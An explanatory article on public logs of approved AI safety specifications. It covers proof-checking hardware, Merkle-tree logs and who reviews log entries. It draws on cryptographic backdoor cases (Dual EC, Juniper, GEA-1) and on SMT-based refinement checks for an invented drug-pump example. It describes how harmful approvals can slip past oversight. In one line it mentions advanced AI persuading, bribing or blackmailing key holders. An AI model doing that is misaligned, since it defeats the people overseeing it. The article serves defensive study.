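# Recognizing a harmful approval among publicly logged AI safety specifications

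## What does a public log of approved AI safety specifications prove?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may run only when a mathematical proof shows that it follows a written safety rule. In the stricter versions, the chip itself refuses to run any program that arrives without such a proof. Someone has to decide which rules count and which program may check the proofs, and every device needs a way to recognize those decisions. A transparency log could make these decisions public. This is an append-only public list whose operator can prove that an entry is in it and that earlier entries are unchanged. Such logs have recorded website certificates for more than a decade.

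No log of AI safety specifications is known to be in operation, so the evidence on how one would work comes from related fields: formal verification (mathematical proof about programs), proof assistants (software for writing machine-checkable proofs), cryptographic standards, and existing logs of certificates and software releases.

### The parts of a safety guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety guarantee from three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a formal description of the AI's surroundings, detailed enough to work out what would happen if the AI gave a particular output. The safety specification is a formal statement of what the AI must never or always do. The verifier supplies evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally this evidence is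 a formal proof, but if nobody can find one, a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure may have to suffice. When the evidence is a proof, a device needs only a proof checker, which is a program or circuit that accepts or rejects proofs.

An invented example makes this concrete. Its numbers suit easy arithmetic and have no clinical meaning. An AI controls a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's bloodstream, under this specification:

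- Assumption: the patient's body weight *w* is between 40 and 150 kg.
- Guarantee: the pump delivers at most 0.10*w* mg in any hour and at most 1.2*w* mg in any rolling 24 hours.

For a 70 kg patient, the limits are 7 mg an hour and 84 mg in any rolling 24 hours. "Rolling" means the 24 hours may start at any moment, so the controller cannot give 84 mg before midnight and another 84 mg after it. At the full 7 mg an hour, the pump reaches the 24-hour limit after twelve hours and must then stop until the earliest doses are more than 24 hours old.

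An assumption is a condition on the surroundings, and the guarantee applies only while that condition holds. It does not hold for a patient of 35 kg, so a controller that emptied the syringe into that patient would still satisfy this specification.

The pump also shows why a specification needs a world model. The controller commands a motor, so the model has to relate turns of the motor to milligrams of drug, using the concentration in the syringe, the volume per turn, and the behavior of a blocked line. If the pharmacy loads the drug at twice the modelled concentration, the proof remains valid but the patient gets double the dose. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a minute takes 10,080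 steps in a week, so with ε at one in 100,000, the bound is only about 90%.

The pump is a favourable case, because Dalrymple and colleagues list medical-device software among the areas where engineers can often write specifications already. Their counterexample is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where "harmful" depends on countless facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. On their scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (everything humans want, in all contexts), a hand-written rule for one limited property, like the pump's, is at level 3. They also consider it a main benefit of the whole approach that observers and regulators can read a concrete specification and dispute the assumptions the developer had to write down.

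### Hardware that refuses unproven programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies the idea to hardware. It starts from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Such code comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provably compliant hardware" that runs only such code. A graphics processor of this type would execute a program only after successfully checking its proof. They want similar controls on drones, DNA synthesizers and chip factories.

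The scheme relies on the fact that finding a proof can mean searching an enormous space of candidates, while checking a finished one is quick and mechanical. The proof checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python code, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let a powerful, untrusted AI write both the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. In their account, humans need to understand only the specification and the checker.

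Progress since then has made the division of labour more realistic. Tegmark (2025), in the November talk *Provably Safe AI*, reported how often AI systems could produce both code and proof from a human-written specification. They succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. Newer models have probably passed those figures. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't improve the specification. If the approved text permits a lethal dose, a program that gives one can still have a valid proof. A flawed proof checker may also accept a program that violates a good specification.

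### Why somebody has to sign

A proof checker compares a proof with a specification but doesn't test whether the specification is any good. A developer could attach a correct proof of a useless specification, such as that the pump never delivers a negative amount of drug. The hardware therefore needs lists of acceptable specifications and proof checkers, and a way to tell genuine lists from forged ones.

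Digital signatures are the usual way to issue approvals. A signing authority keeps a secret key, and each device stores the matching public key. To approve a specification or proof checker, the authority signs a statement that devices may rely on it. Before running the pump controller, the hardware would verify the signature on the approval, confirm that the specification it received is the approved one, and run the approved checker on the controller's proof.

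Who should hold the secret key is a political question that the proposals answer only in outline. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their approach to drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Society would agree on the safety standards, and hardware would enforce them automatically. They also describe "meta-contracts", formal rules about who may create or change other rules, such as a voting procedure. Dalrymple and colleagues would like collective deliberation to determine which risks are acceptable. Under any such procedure, someone must still sign with the key, and the signing authority would be a small group with too much power. Tegmark and Omohundro warn, in their discussion of nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, that such groups become targets and that advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people.

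A signature alone doesn't let outsiders see what the authority has approved. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* uses the example of an invented manufacturer, PhoneCo, whose phones install any update that carries its signature. A thief who steals the signing key can produce malicious updates that every phone accepts. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* points out that the thief could send such an update to a single targeted user, and nobody else would see it. Similarly, someone who steals or misuses an approval key could send one hospital's pumps an approval that no regulator has read. If devices accept only approvals that appear in a public log, the attacker has to put the approval where others can find it.

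### What the log's proofs establish

The log relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a fingerprint. The log's operator arranges the entries' fingerprints in a Merkle tree, which the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) defines as a binary tree where each node above the leaves is a hash of its children. The hash at the top, the root, depends on every entry, so altering one digit in an old specification changes the root.

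Suppose a log has four entries with fingerprints h1 to h4. The operator hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, and hashes those two results to get the root. To show that the pump specification is the third entry, the operator provides an inclusion proof consisting of h4 and h12. A device computes h3 from its own copy of the entry, then h34, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. The proof stays short as the log grows, at about 20 hashes for a million entries.

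A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log extends an older one. If the four entries grow to eight, the old root becomes the hash of the left half of the new tree. The operator supplies the hash of the right half, and anyone who kept the old root can combine the two hashes and check that the result matches the new root. If the operator had changed the second entry in the meantime, they could not supply a hash that passes this check.

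The operator commits to a particular state of the log by signing a checkpoint. In the format documented on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for the Go programming language, a checkpoint holds the number of entries, the root hash and a signature. According to the *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Trillian, an open-source program for running such logs, the signature asserts that the checkpoint is consistent with all earlier checkpoints and that every statement it covers is immutable and discoverable. Discoverable means that the people who would check a statement can find it without a tip from those who rely on it. The same document says that the signature "states nothing about the veracity of any Claim", that is, about whether the entries are true.

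So the log would give equally good inclusion proofs for an approval of the pump specification with an hourly limit of 0.10*w* and for one with a limit of 1.0*w*, and the same signature would cover both.

Someone must also check the claims that the signature does cover. A dishonest operator could keep two lists and sign checkpoints for both, showing one to the devices and the other to the auditors. Each list would look consistent on its own. Independent parties, called witnesses, can expose this by sharing the checkpoints they have seen. According to Trillian's document, entries are tamper-evident only if a checkpoint that covers them is available outside the operator's control. Some misconduct leaves no proof, such as an operator refusing to give a particular client its inclusion proof.

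Newer standards set the same limit on what a log can prove. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026), an IETF standards document, describes a general service for logging signed statements about products. The service checks a statement's metadata against its admission rules, records the statement and returns a receipt, which a device can later verify without a network connection. The statement's content is opaque to the service, and the issuer may encrypt it. A service could therefore follow this architecture and issue a valid receipt for a safety specification that no outsider can read. Birkholz and colleagues claim only that transparency makes a dishonest issuer accountable, not that it stops one.

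The difference is easy to miss because "verifying a log" has several meanings. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates four: checking that an entry is present, that the log has only grown, that all users see the same entries, and that the entries themselves are free of wrongdoing. Standard software libraries handle the first three. With those checks, nobody has to trust the log's operator, but in the article's words, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." It compares an unread log to shop security cameras that nobody watches, whose footage helps to reconstruct a theft but does not prevent it.

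### Who is supposed to read the entries

The Claimant Model is a way to work out who must do what in such a system. A claimant makes a claim in a signed statement. A believer relies on the claim to take an action that would be unreasonable if the claim were false. A verifier checks whether the claim is true, and an arbiter acts if it is false. One organization may fill several of these roles.

Guaranteed-safe AI uses "verifier" for the component that produces the safety guarantee, so "reviewer" is a better name here for anyone who examines log entries to judge whether their claims are true. With that change, the two existing illustrations and a log of approvals correspond as follows.

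| Role | Website certificates | PhoneCo's updates | Approvals of specifications and proof checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Certificate authority | PhoneCo | Signing authority |
| Believer | Web browser | Update app on the phone | Hardware that runs the AI |
| Reviewer | Owner of the domain | PhoneCo's security team and an outside security company | Undecided |
| Arbiter | Browser vendor | PhoneCo's security team, regulators, the press | Whoever can withdraw an approval or replace a key |

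The gap in the last column is due to the kind of claim being logged. In the established logs, reviewers can check a definite fact. A domain owner knows whether they requested a certificate. In the log of Go software packages, anyone can run a program that looks for two different hashes under the same version number. For one log of device firmware, anyone can rebuild the program from its source code and check whether its hash matches the logged one.

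An approval contains some claims of this simple kind and one that is much harder to check. Trillian's documentation requires that reviewers between them cover every part of a compound claim. In PhoneCo's case, only PhoneCo can say whether a logged hash belongs to a genuine release, anyone can check whether a version number occurs twice, and a security company has to analyze the update to determine whether it is free of known attack vectors. For the pump, a program can confirm that the approved text matches its hash, and the signing authority can confirm that it meant to issue the approval. The harder claim is that 7 mg in an hour is a safe ceiling for every 70 kg patient who might be connected to that pump, and a reviewer would need to know some medicine as well as some logic to check it.

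Under the model, claims must also be falsifiable and recoverable from the statement alone. A bare approval, just a hash and a signature, meets both requirements poorly. It directs devices to rely on a text without naming any hazard the text is meant to rule out, so a critic has nothing definite to refute.

A log cannot prove that its search results are complete. A reviewer who cares only about drug pumps must therefore download and inspect every entry at least once, unless someone adds a verifiable map, a data structure that lets reviewers check search results.

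A pump that accepts an approval as soon as it appears in the log follows what Trillian's documentation calls "trust but verify", and acts before anyone has reviewed the claim. That can be reasonable when the stakes are low and the claimant has a good record. The alternative, "verify before use", makes the pump wait until a reviewer has examined the claim. This is better when the risk is an overdose, because revoking a signature can't reverse one. Under either approach, the arbiter must be able to control what the devices accept. In the PhoneCo example, spotting a malicious entry achieves nothing if the phones keep installing it. Similarly, a pump that can't receive the withdrawal of an approval would keep acting on it.

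## How can an approval be harmful and still look routine?

Google's *Clarify your verifiable system design*, a questionnaire for people planning a log, asks whether they can define a "malicious" entry. Website certificates need only one definition, while the software updates in Google's PhoneCo example need three, though nobody in that example analyzes every update for malware. An approval of a safety specification can go wrong in even more ways.

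### Where the harm can sit

The drug pump, with its ceiling of 0.10*w* mg an hour for patients between 40 and 150 kg, can illustrate them all.

- A looser guarantee: a revision raises the hourly ceiling to 0.15*w* mg.
- A narrower assumption: a revision moves the lower weight limit from 40 to 50 kg, and the pump no longer owes a patient of 45 kg anything.
- A changed definition behind an unchanged text: the specification takes the word "delivered" from a shared library, and someone edits the library so that doses a nurse triggers by hand don't count.
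- A false or contradictory statement in the world model: one line gives the syringe 50 ml and another gives it 60 ml, and since logic lets anyone derive any statement from a contradiction, every controller gets a valid proof.
- The wrong class of system: the authority extends a ceiling that suits one drug to pumps that deliver another drug, ten times as potent.
- A defective proof checker: the program skips the test that a lemma cited in a proof has a proof of its own, or it contains an extra axiom that contradicts the others.
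- Two entries that do harm only together: one approval lets each pump run up to the full ceiling, another lets a ward connect two pumps to one patient, and the patient gets double the dose.

Engineers also make most of these changes for good reasons. New clinical evidence can justify a higher ceiling, children may get their own specification, and libraries need maintenance. Someone who compares the old and new specifications would see the raised ceiling and the narrower weight range, but the other five changes don't alter the text.

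### Malice and error can look identical

A backdoor is a flaw that somebody put in on purpose and can exploit. A raised ceiling could be part of an attack, a typing error, or a medical judgement that the reviewer disagrees with, and the entry looks the same in all three cases. A competent saboteur will also prefer a flaw that looks like a mistake, because they may keep their position if someone finds it.

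A reviewer can often show that an entry is harmful but not whether anyone intended the harm. Intent makes no difference to the patient, but it matters a lot to the signing authority. If the entry was an honest mistake, the authority can correct it, but if it was sabotage, the authority has to distrust everything else the same person approved. An attacker who finds an honest mistake before the reviewers do can also use it as a backdoor.

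The closest evidence on harmful approvals comes from cryptographic standards. There, too, a small body approves a technical text, manufacturers build it into devices, and most users never read it.

### The two points in Dual EC

Computers need unpredictable numbers for secret keys. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a little true randomness into a long stream of numbers, computing each one from an internal state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later number. Encryption protocols send some of the generator's outputs unencrypted when they set up a connection, so it must be infeasible to work out the state from an output.

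Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a random number generator that came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in a standard, SP 800-90, in June 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Computing *s*P, the sum of *s* copies of P, is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover *s* from *s*P on the curves in the standard.

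When its current state is *s*, the generator outputs the x-coordinate of *s*Q without the top 16 bits. Its next state is the x-coordinate of *s*P.

P is a multiple of Q, so P = *d*Q for some number *d*. Whoever chose the points could have generated them using a secret number and therefore known *d*. That person could take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and recover *s*Q. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*·*s*Q = *s*·*d*Q = *s*P, which contains the next state.

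We can illustrate the trick with small whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let Q be 7 and *d* be 5, so that P is 35. From state 10, the generator outputs 10 × 7 = 70 and moves to 10 × 35 = 350, which leaves a remainder of 47. An attacker who sees the 70 computes 5 × 70 = 350 and also gets 47. Anyone could find *d* by division in this example, but on the curve, as far as is publicly known, only someone who used *d* to construct the points would have it.

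*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports how long the attack takes against real software for secure web connections. The research team didn't know the real *d*, so they replaced the points with a pair of their own. On a 16-processor cluster, they recovered the state from one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in less than three seconds and from another in about an hour.

### What gave Dual EC away

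Most of the warning signs were in published documents. Dual EC was thousands of times slower than its alternatives. In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was biased, and in May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his attack. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the bias. Schneier (2007) argued in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* that including the generator made no engineering sense, because it was too slow for anyone to use willingly and swapping one generator for another is easy.

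Slowness and bias may just be signs of bad design, but the unexplained Q was a more specific warning sign. In August 2007, Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson gave a short talk at the Crypto conference. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they objected that the standard gave Q as a constant without stating its origin, and then described the attack.

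People inside the process had asked about Q much earlier. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST wrote to Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could also be generated in a way that leaves no such key, but that the NSA "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote a decade later that he hadn't seen the significance of this at the time. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported the attack to the American standards body ANSI in 2005, and the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

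NIST then added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised them not to. In another paragraph, it denied government certification to anyone who did. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen call it amazing how blindly NIST trusted the NSA. NIST could have generated a new Q with little effort, which would have made exploitation much harder.

The March 2007 revision is the part of this history that most resembles a routine log entry. The 2006 standard let users mix additional input, such as the time of day, into the state before each request. Fresh input changed *s* between an output and the next step, so knowing *s*P no longer gave the attacker the next state, and in many practical cases the backdoor failed. The revision added one more state update at the end of every request. The attacker could now compute the new state first and deal with the additional input afterwards,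 guessing it where necessary. NIST said the change improved security by protecting earlier numbers if someone stole the state. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen describe a simpler and more efficient fix that would have fully provided that protection. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) offers the theory, still unconfirmed, that NIST had disabled the backdoor without knowing it existed, and that the NSA persuaded NIST to make the change.

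### Why the warning didn't settle the matter

Shumow and Ferguson showed that *d* exists and what someone who knew it could do, but they could not show that anyone knew it. The published constant would look the same whether the designer had picked Q at random or secretly kept *d*. To find *d*, an outsider would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem that the curve's security depends on.

Opinions therefore differed. Schneier told readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. A commenter on the blog post *Is there a backdoor in NIST's SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007) thought the accusation was unfair to the NSA and a backdoor was unlikely. NIST kept the algorithm in the standard because, as it wrote to Schneier, it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers.

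At the end of 2007, Dual EC was in dozens of commercial libraries, as anyone could have seen from NIST's own list of validated products, yet academic cryptographers regarded it as dead. It was also the default generator in BSAFE, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made it the default. The experts who understood the flaw didn't choose the generator, and no one had to follow their judgment.

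The evidence about intent came from a leak six years after the talk. In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That month, NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC and, as the blog post *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes, RSA told developers to stop using the algorithm, which was RSA's own default.

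Richard George, a technical director at the NSA until 2011, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator only for its own use, that it was too ugly and slow to attract anyone else, and that others were welcome to choose their own parameters. That last claim doesn't fit the certification rule, but no outsider has ever produced *d*.

An arbiter for a log of approvals would face the same choice as NIST in 2007 when a reviewer can prove that harm is possible but not that anybody plans it. If the arbiter insists on evidence of intent, it may have to wait for a leak to provide it.

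### Juniper's changed constant

Dual EC did further damage at Juniper Networks, whose NetScreen routers encrypt traffic between offices. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened from dozens of releases of ScreenOS, the routers' operating system.

Juniper introduced Dual EC in October 2008 and seemed to have taken two precautions. It used its own Q, and it passed the output through an older generator, X9.31, so that no raw Dual EC numbers would leave the device. But the X9.31 loop never ran, because it required a counter to be at most 31, and a subroutine called just before the loop had already set that counter to 32. The raw Dual EC output therefore stayed in the buffer from which other parts of the system took their random numbers.

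Two further changes in the same release completed the vulnerability. The device now called that subroutine for every request instead of every 10,000, and the random value it sent unencrypted at the start of a connection grew from 20 bytes to 32, which exceeds the minimum of 26 an attacker needs. Checkoway and colleagues judge each of these changes critical to the attack, along with Dual EC itself, but individually they look like ordinary engineering. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made them all. The company has never explained how it generated its Q or why it chose Dual EC.

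Around 2012 an intruder with access to Juniper's source code replaced the constant Q. The intruder had to change only one other thing, the answer the device expected when it tested its own generator. Whoever had made the new Q could then presumably read the customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper shipped the altered constant for more than three years. In 2013 it assured customers in writing that ScreenOS used Juniper's own points and put the generator's output through X9.31, and both statements were false. An internal code review exposed the change in December 2015. Juniper's first repair was to restore its old Q.

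Outside checks also failed. An accredited laboratory certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 never ran. After the announcement, several experienced researchers read the routine knowing that it probably contained a bug, but they missed the shared counter until Willem Pinckaers spotted it. Statistical tests could not have helped, because numbers made with the attacker's Q look just as random as numbers made with Juniper's.

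A public log of ScreenOS's constants would probably have exposed the intruder sooner, since Juniper's staff would have seen an entry they hadn't made. It would have helped much less with the 2008 release, which Juniper issued itself. A reviewer would have had to read all the changes in that release together to see a reason to object.

### A plausible reason for almost any number

The unexplained Q was the main clue, so one remedy might be to require a public reason for every constant. Designers of elliptic-curve standards tried this, and *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) examines how well it works. The paper is a mock manual for a saboteur named Jerry, who knows a secret weakness in a small share of all curves and wants one of those curves in a standard.

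Some cryptographic standards derive an elliptic curve by hashing a published seed, so that nobody can choose the curve directly. An attacker can try seeds until the hash gives a curve with a secret weakness, then publish that seed as though it were the first one tried. Researchers tested this using a harmless stand-in for the weakness, a curve constant that begins with the characters BADA55EC, which occurs about once in four billion tries. They found one such curve in seven hours on 41 graphics cards.

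Critics of unexplained seeds proposed "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", which take the seed from the digits of a famous constant such as π or *e*. Jerry can still choose the procedure, including which constant to use. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues allowed themselves 17 constants and their reciprocals, ten variants of one hash function, about two places to start reading the digits, and in many cases a choice between rounding and cutting off. Those four decisions yield about a thousand procedures (34 × 10 × 2 × 1.5 = 1,020). With a few more, such as the length of the seed and the way to count upwards from it, they reached roughly a million. They looked for the shorter string BADA55 anywhere in one constant. Each procedure has about a one in 131,000 chance of producing it, so a million should produce around eight hits.

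They published one of the hits with a respectable explanation for each step. For example, it used the newest hash function at its highest security level, and it started from cos(1) because an older standard already used sin(1). Johannes Merkle, who had worked on a rival set of curves called Brainpool, objected that cos(1) was an arbitrary choice and that π and *e* were far more prominent. In response, according to the BADA55 Research Team's *New VPR curves* (2015), the team presented a second curve, made from *e*, that also contained BADA55.

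The researchers found that people who see a single finished procedure usually think of only a few ways it could have been different, and can't believe there are a million. They also found that most of the standard Brainpool curves did not come from the procedure in the Brainpool standard. A later document gave a procedure that does produce them, but the researchers found no mention of the discrepancy in Brainpool's publications. Perhaps nobody ever ran the check that was supposed to make the curves trustworthy.

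The numbers in a safety specification similarly depend on the author's choices. To justify a dose ceiling, an author selects the studies, the patients to exclude, the safety margin, the rounding and so on. Ten decisions with three defensible options each allow 59,049 derivations (3¹⁰). An author who wants a high ceiling can work through them before writing the justification, then show the reviewer only one that produces a high ceiling.

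### GEA-1, a weakness hidden for two decades

Everything about Dual EC was public except *d* and the origin of Q. Users of GEA-1, a cipher that protected mobile internet traffic in the early 2000s, couldn't read the algorithm at all. Experts at the European standards body ETSI designed it in 1998 with a 64-bit key and kept it secret. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained it from an anonymous source and published the first full analysis, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), 23 years after it was designed.

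The cipher GEA-1 spreads the key material over three registers, of 31, 32 and 33 bits. Each register can start in every possible state, so testing any one alone reveals no flaw. Together, the 31-bit and 33-bit registers should have close to 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but they have only 2⁴⁰, about 17 million times fewer. An attacker can search those states separately from the remaining register, so the cipher is only as strong as one with a 40-bit key.

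Beierle and colleagues then tested whether this could be an accident. They replaced the wiring of the two registers with random alternatives of the same type a million times, and none came close to as large a loss. Christof Beierle compares the odds of it happening by chance to getting six correct numbers in the German lottery twice in a row, in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021). The motive is also on record. ETSI's design report required that the algorithm be "generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time, and a 1998 French decree relaxed the rules for ciphers breakable in at most 2⁴⁰ trials. ETSI's evaluators nevertheless called the security "adequate".

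Here the algorithm itself contained strong evidence of intent, which is rare. The researchers could detect it because an honest designer would have picked the wiring more or less at random, so they could generate a million honest designs for comparison. Nobody can generate a comparison set like that for a dose ceiling. The method was inconclusive even for GEA-2, the successor from about a year later. That cipher is also weak and can be broken in about 2⁴⁵ steps, but the researchers found no comparable pattern and think its designers probably just did a poor job.

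People disagree about whether to call a weakness of this kind a backdoor. In 2023 the security company Midnight Blue used the word for a cipher that reduces 80-bit keys to 32 bits in TETRA, another ETSI radio standard. ETSI (2023) rejected the term, saying that export regulations determine the strength of the encryption. In a report by Urgent Communications, Wouter Bokslag of Midnight Blue answered that deliberately weakening a cipher without telling the public is what the word means. A signing authority under government pressure could likewise loosen a specification in good conscience and record the approval as routine.

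Removing the bad standard also took a long time. ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the researchers still found it in current Android and iOS phones eight years later.

### The cases nobody has found

Dual EC, Juniper and GEA-1 show that a harmful text can pass expert committees and certification and stay in use for years. Nobody knows how often this happens, because undiscovered backdoors can't be counted. The known ones are probably not typical, since a more careful saboteur would have avoided the unusual slowness and unexplained constant that drew attention to Dual EC.

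Much of what the public knows also came out by luck, through a leak about Dual EC and an anonymous source for GEA-1. Even people who find a flaw may keep quiet. Two researchers at Certicom had discovered the Dual EC attack by January 2005. According to Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, the two researchers apparently didn't report it to ANSI, though both took part in ANSI's discussions, and Certicom sought patents on exploiting the weakness and on avoiding it.

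The comparison also leaves out apparently harmless cases. France's cybersecurity agency published a standard curve in 2011 without justifying its constants, as the Chinese authority for commercial cryptography had done in 2010. Both curves pass the usual tests against known attacks on the underlying mathematical problem, and Bernstein, Chou and colleagues present no evidence of a hidden weakness in either. A reviewer who objected to every unexplained constant would have caught Dual EC, but would also have flagged these two curves, perhaps wrongly.

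## Can software check that a new specification is at least as strict as the old one?

Reviewing the pump's first specification takes medical knowledge, but most later entries in a log would probably revise an earlier one. For those, a reviewer can start with the narrower question of whether the new text allows anything the old text forbade. Software can often answer it, and the answer doesn't depend on the author's motives or on whether the old text was any good.

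### What refinement means

A specification consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G. A "situation" is a complete record of one treatment, with the patient's weight, the state of the pump's sensors, and the time and size of every dose. The specification allows a situation if A implies G, so it forbids only the situations in which A is true and G is false.

A revision replaces A and G with A′ and G′. The new specification refines the old one if the old one already allowed every situation that the new one allows. It weakens the old one exactly when at least one situation satisfies this formula, in which ⇒ means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not":

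(A′ ⇒ G′) ∧ A ∧ ¬G

The part in brackets means the new specification allows the situation, and the rest means the old one forbade it. For example, raising the lower weight limit to 50 kg makes A′ false for a 45 kg patient, so the new specification allows 60 mg in an hour, while the old one allowed at most 4.5 mg.

There is also a simpler test with two parts:

- A implies A′.
- A and G′ together imply G.

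If both hold, the revision can't weaken the specification. In any situation that the new specification allows and where A holds, A′ also holds by the first part. The new specification therefore requires G′, and G follows by the second part. Programmers know this as the rule that a new version may assume less about its surroundings and must guarantee at least as much.

The second part is also necessary, because the new specification allows any situation where A and G′ hold but G does not, and the old one forbade it. The first part is slightly stricter than necessary. Suppose a revision adds the assumption that the pump has delivered at least one dose. A no longer implies A′, since the pump may have been idle, but an idle pump can't break a dose limit, so the revision allows nothing new. The full formula correctly accepts this revision, while the two-part test wrongly rejects it. The test is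 still useful because it shows whether a problem lies in the assumption or the guarantee.

### How a solver searches

An SMT solver is a program that takes a formula with unknowns and looks for values that make it true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are rules for particular kinds of data, such as numbers, text or sets. To compare two specifications, a reviewer gives the solver the formula for weakening. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe a counterexample, which is a situation that the new specification allows and the old one did not. If the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, no such situation exists and the new specification refines the old one. The solver may also stop without an answer and return "unknown".

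The solver first looks for a way to mark each comparison, such as "the dose is at most 7 mg", as true or false that satisfies the formula's ands, ors and nots. It then checks whether the arithmetic allows those choices together. If two of them contradict each other, it permanently rules out that pair and looks for another set of choices.

*AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on generating access rules with AI, points out that tests compare two policies only on a finite list of requests, while a solver can establish that one policy includes the other for every possible request. The counterexample also helps reviewers who can't read the formula. A clinician may not know what A′ ⇒ G′ means, but can judge a case like "70 kg, faulty sensor, 50 mg in an hour".

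### Four revisions of the pump

The old specification limits a 70 kg patient to 7 mg in any hour and 84 mg in any rolling 24 hours. The table shows what four revisions would change for this patient.

| Revision | Newly allowed | Newly forbidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly ceiling of 0.08*w* mg | Nothing | 7 mg in an hour | Refines |
| Added assumption: the flow sensor reports OK | 50 mg in an hour with a faulty sensor | Nothing | Weakens |
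| Same text, but "24 hours" now means a calendar day | 168 mg within 24 hours | Nothing | Weakens |
| Hourly ceiling of 0.08*w* mg, daily ceiling of 1.3*w* mg | 91 mg within 24 hours | 7 mg in an hour | Weakens, and neither version refines the other |

**The lower hourly ceiling.** Let *h* be the largest dose in any hour, *d* the largest in any rolling 24 hours, and *w* the patient's weight in kilograms. A counterexample must meet the new guarantee but break the old one, so either *h* must exceed 0.10*w* or *d* must exceed 1.2*w*. The first is impossible because the new guarantee limits *h* to 0.08*w*, and the second is impossible because the daily ceiling is still 1.2*w*. The solver therefore rules out a counterexample for every weight from 40 to 150 kg, including the 70 kg patient, whose new limit is 5.6 mg an hour.

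For simplicity, this example assumes that the sensor's state stays the same throughout a situation. The solver makes A′ false by setting the sensor to "faulty", and it can then choose any dose above the old limit, such as 50 mg in an hour. The engineer may have had a good reason for changing the assumption, since a controller can't measure its output with a broken sensor. But it would be safer to leave the assumption alone and add a guarantee that the motor stops when the sensor reports a fault. The new specification would then refine the old one.

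**The calendar day.** The two texts are identical, and only the library that defines "24 hours" has changed. The solver can catch this if we divide two days into 48 clock hours and treat each hour's dose as a separate unknown. The old definition limits the total dose in each of 25 stretches of 24 hours, one starting at each hour from midnight to the following midnight. The new definition limits it only in the first and last stretches, which are the two calendar days. The solver can therefore put 7 mg into every hour from noon on the first day to noon on the second. Each calendar day gets 84 mg, but the patient receives 168 mg in 24 hours.

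The solver finds this only if the reviewer's software expands the definitions. If the software leaves "dose in 24 hours" as a name shared by both versions, the two formulas match exactly and it reports no difference. The software has to take each version's definitions from the library that was current for that version, and keep the two sets under separate names. Spichkova (2014), in *Refinement-Based Specification*, likewise insists that developers specify what they mean by "refinement" at each step, and lists a change of time granularity as one possible meaning.

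The mixed revision lowers the hourly ceiling by 20%, to 5.6 mg, and an author could truthfully say so in the summary of the change. But at that rate the pump can now run for 16.25 hours and deliver 91 mg in a day, where it previously had to stop at 84 mg. To learn how the two versions relate, a reviewer has to run the solver in both directions. One run shows that only the new version allows 91 mg in a day, and the other shows that only the old version allows 7 mg in an hour.

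### How Amazon compares access policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, already offers such comparisons commercially. Its customers write policies that specify who may do what with which machine or file. An AWS command-line tool classifies one set of policies relative to another as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The pump's sensor and calendar-day revisions would be "more permissive", and the mixed revision would be "incomparable".

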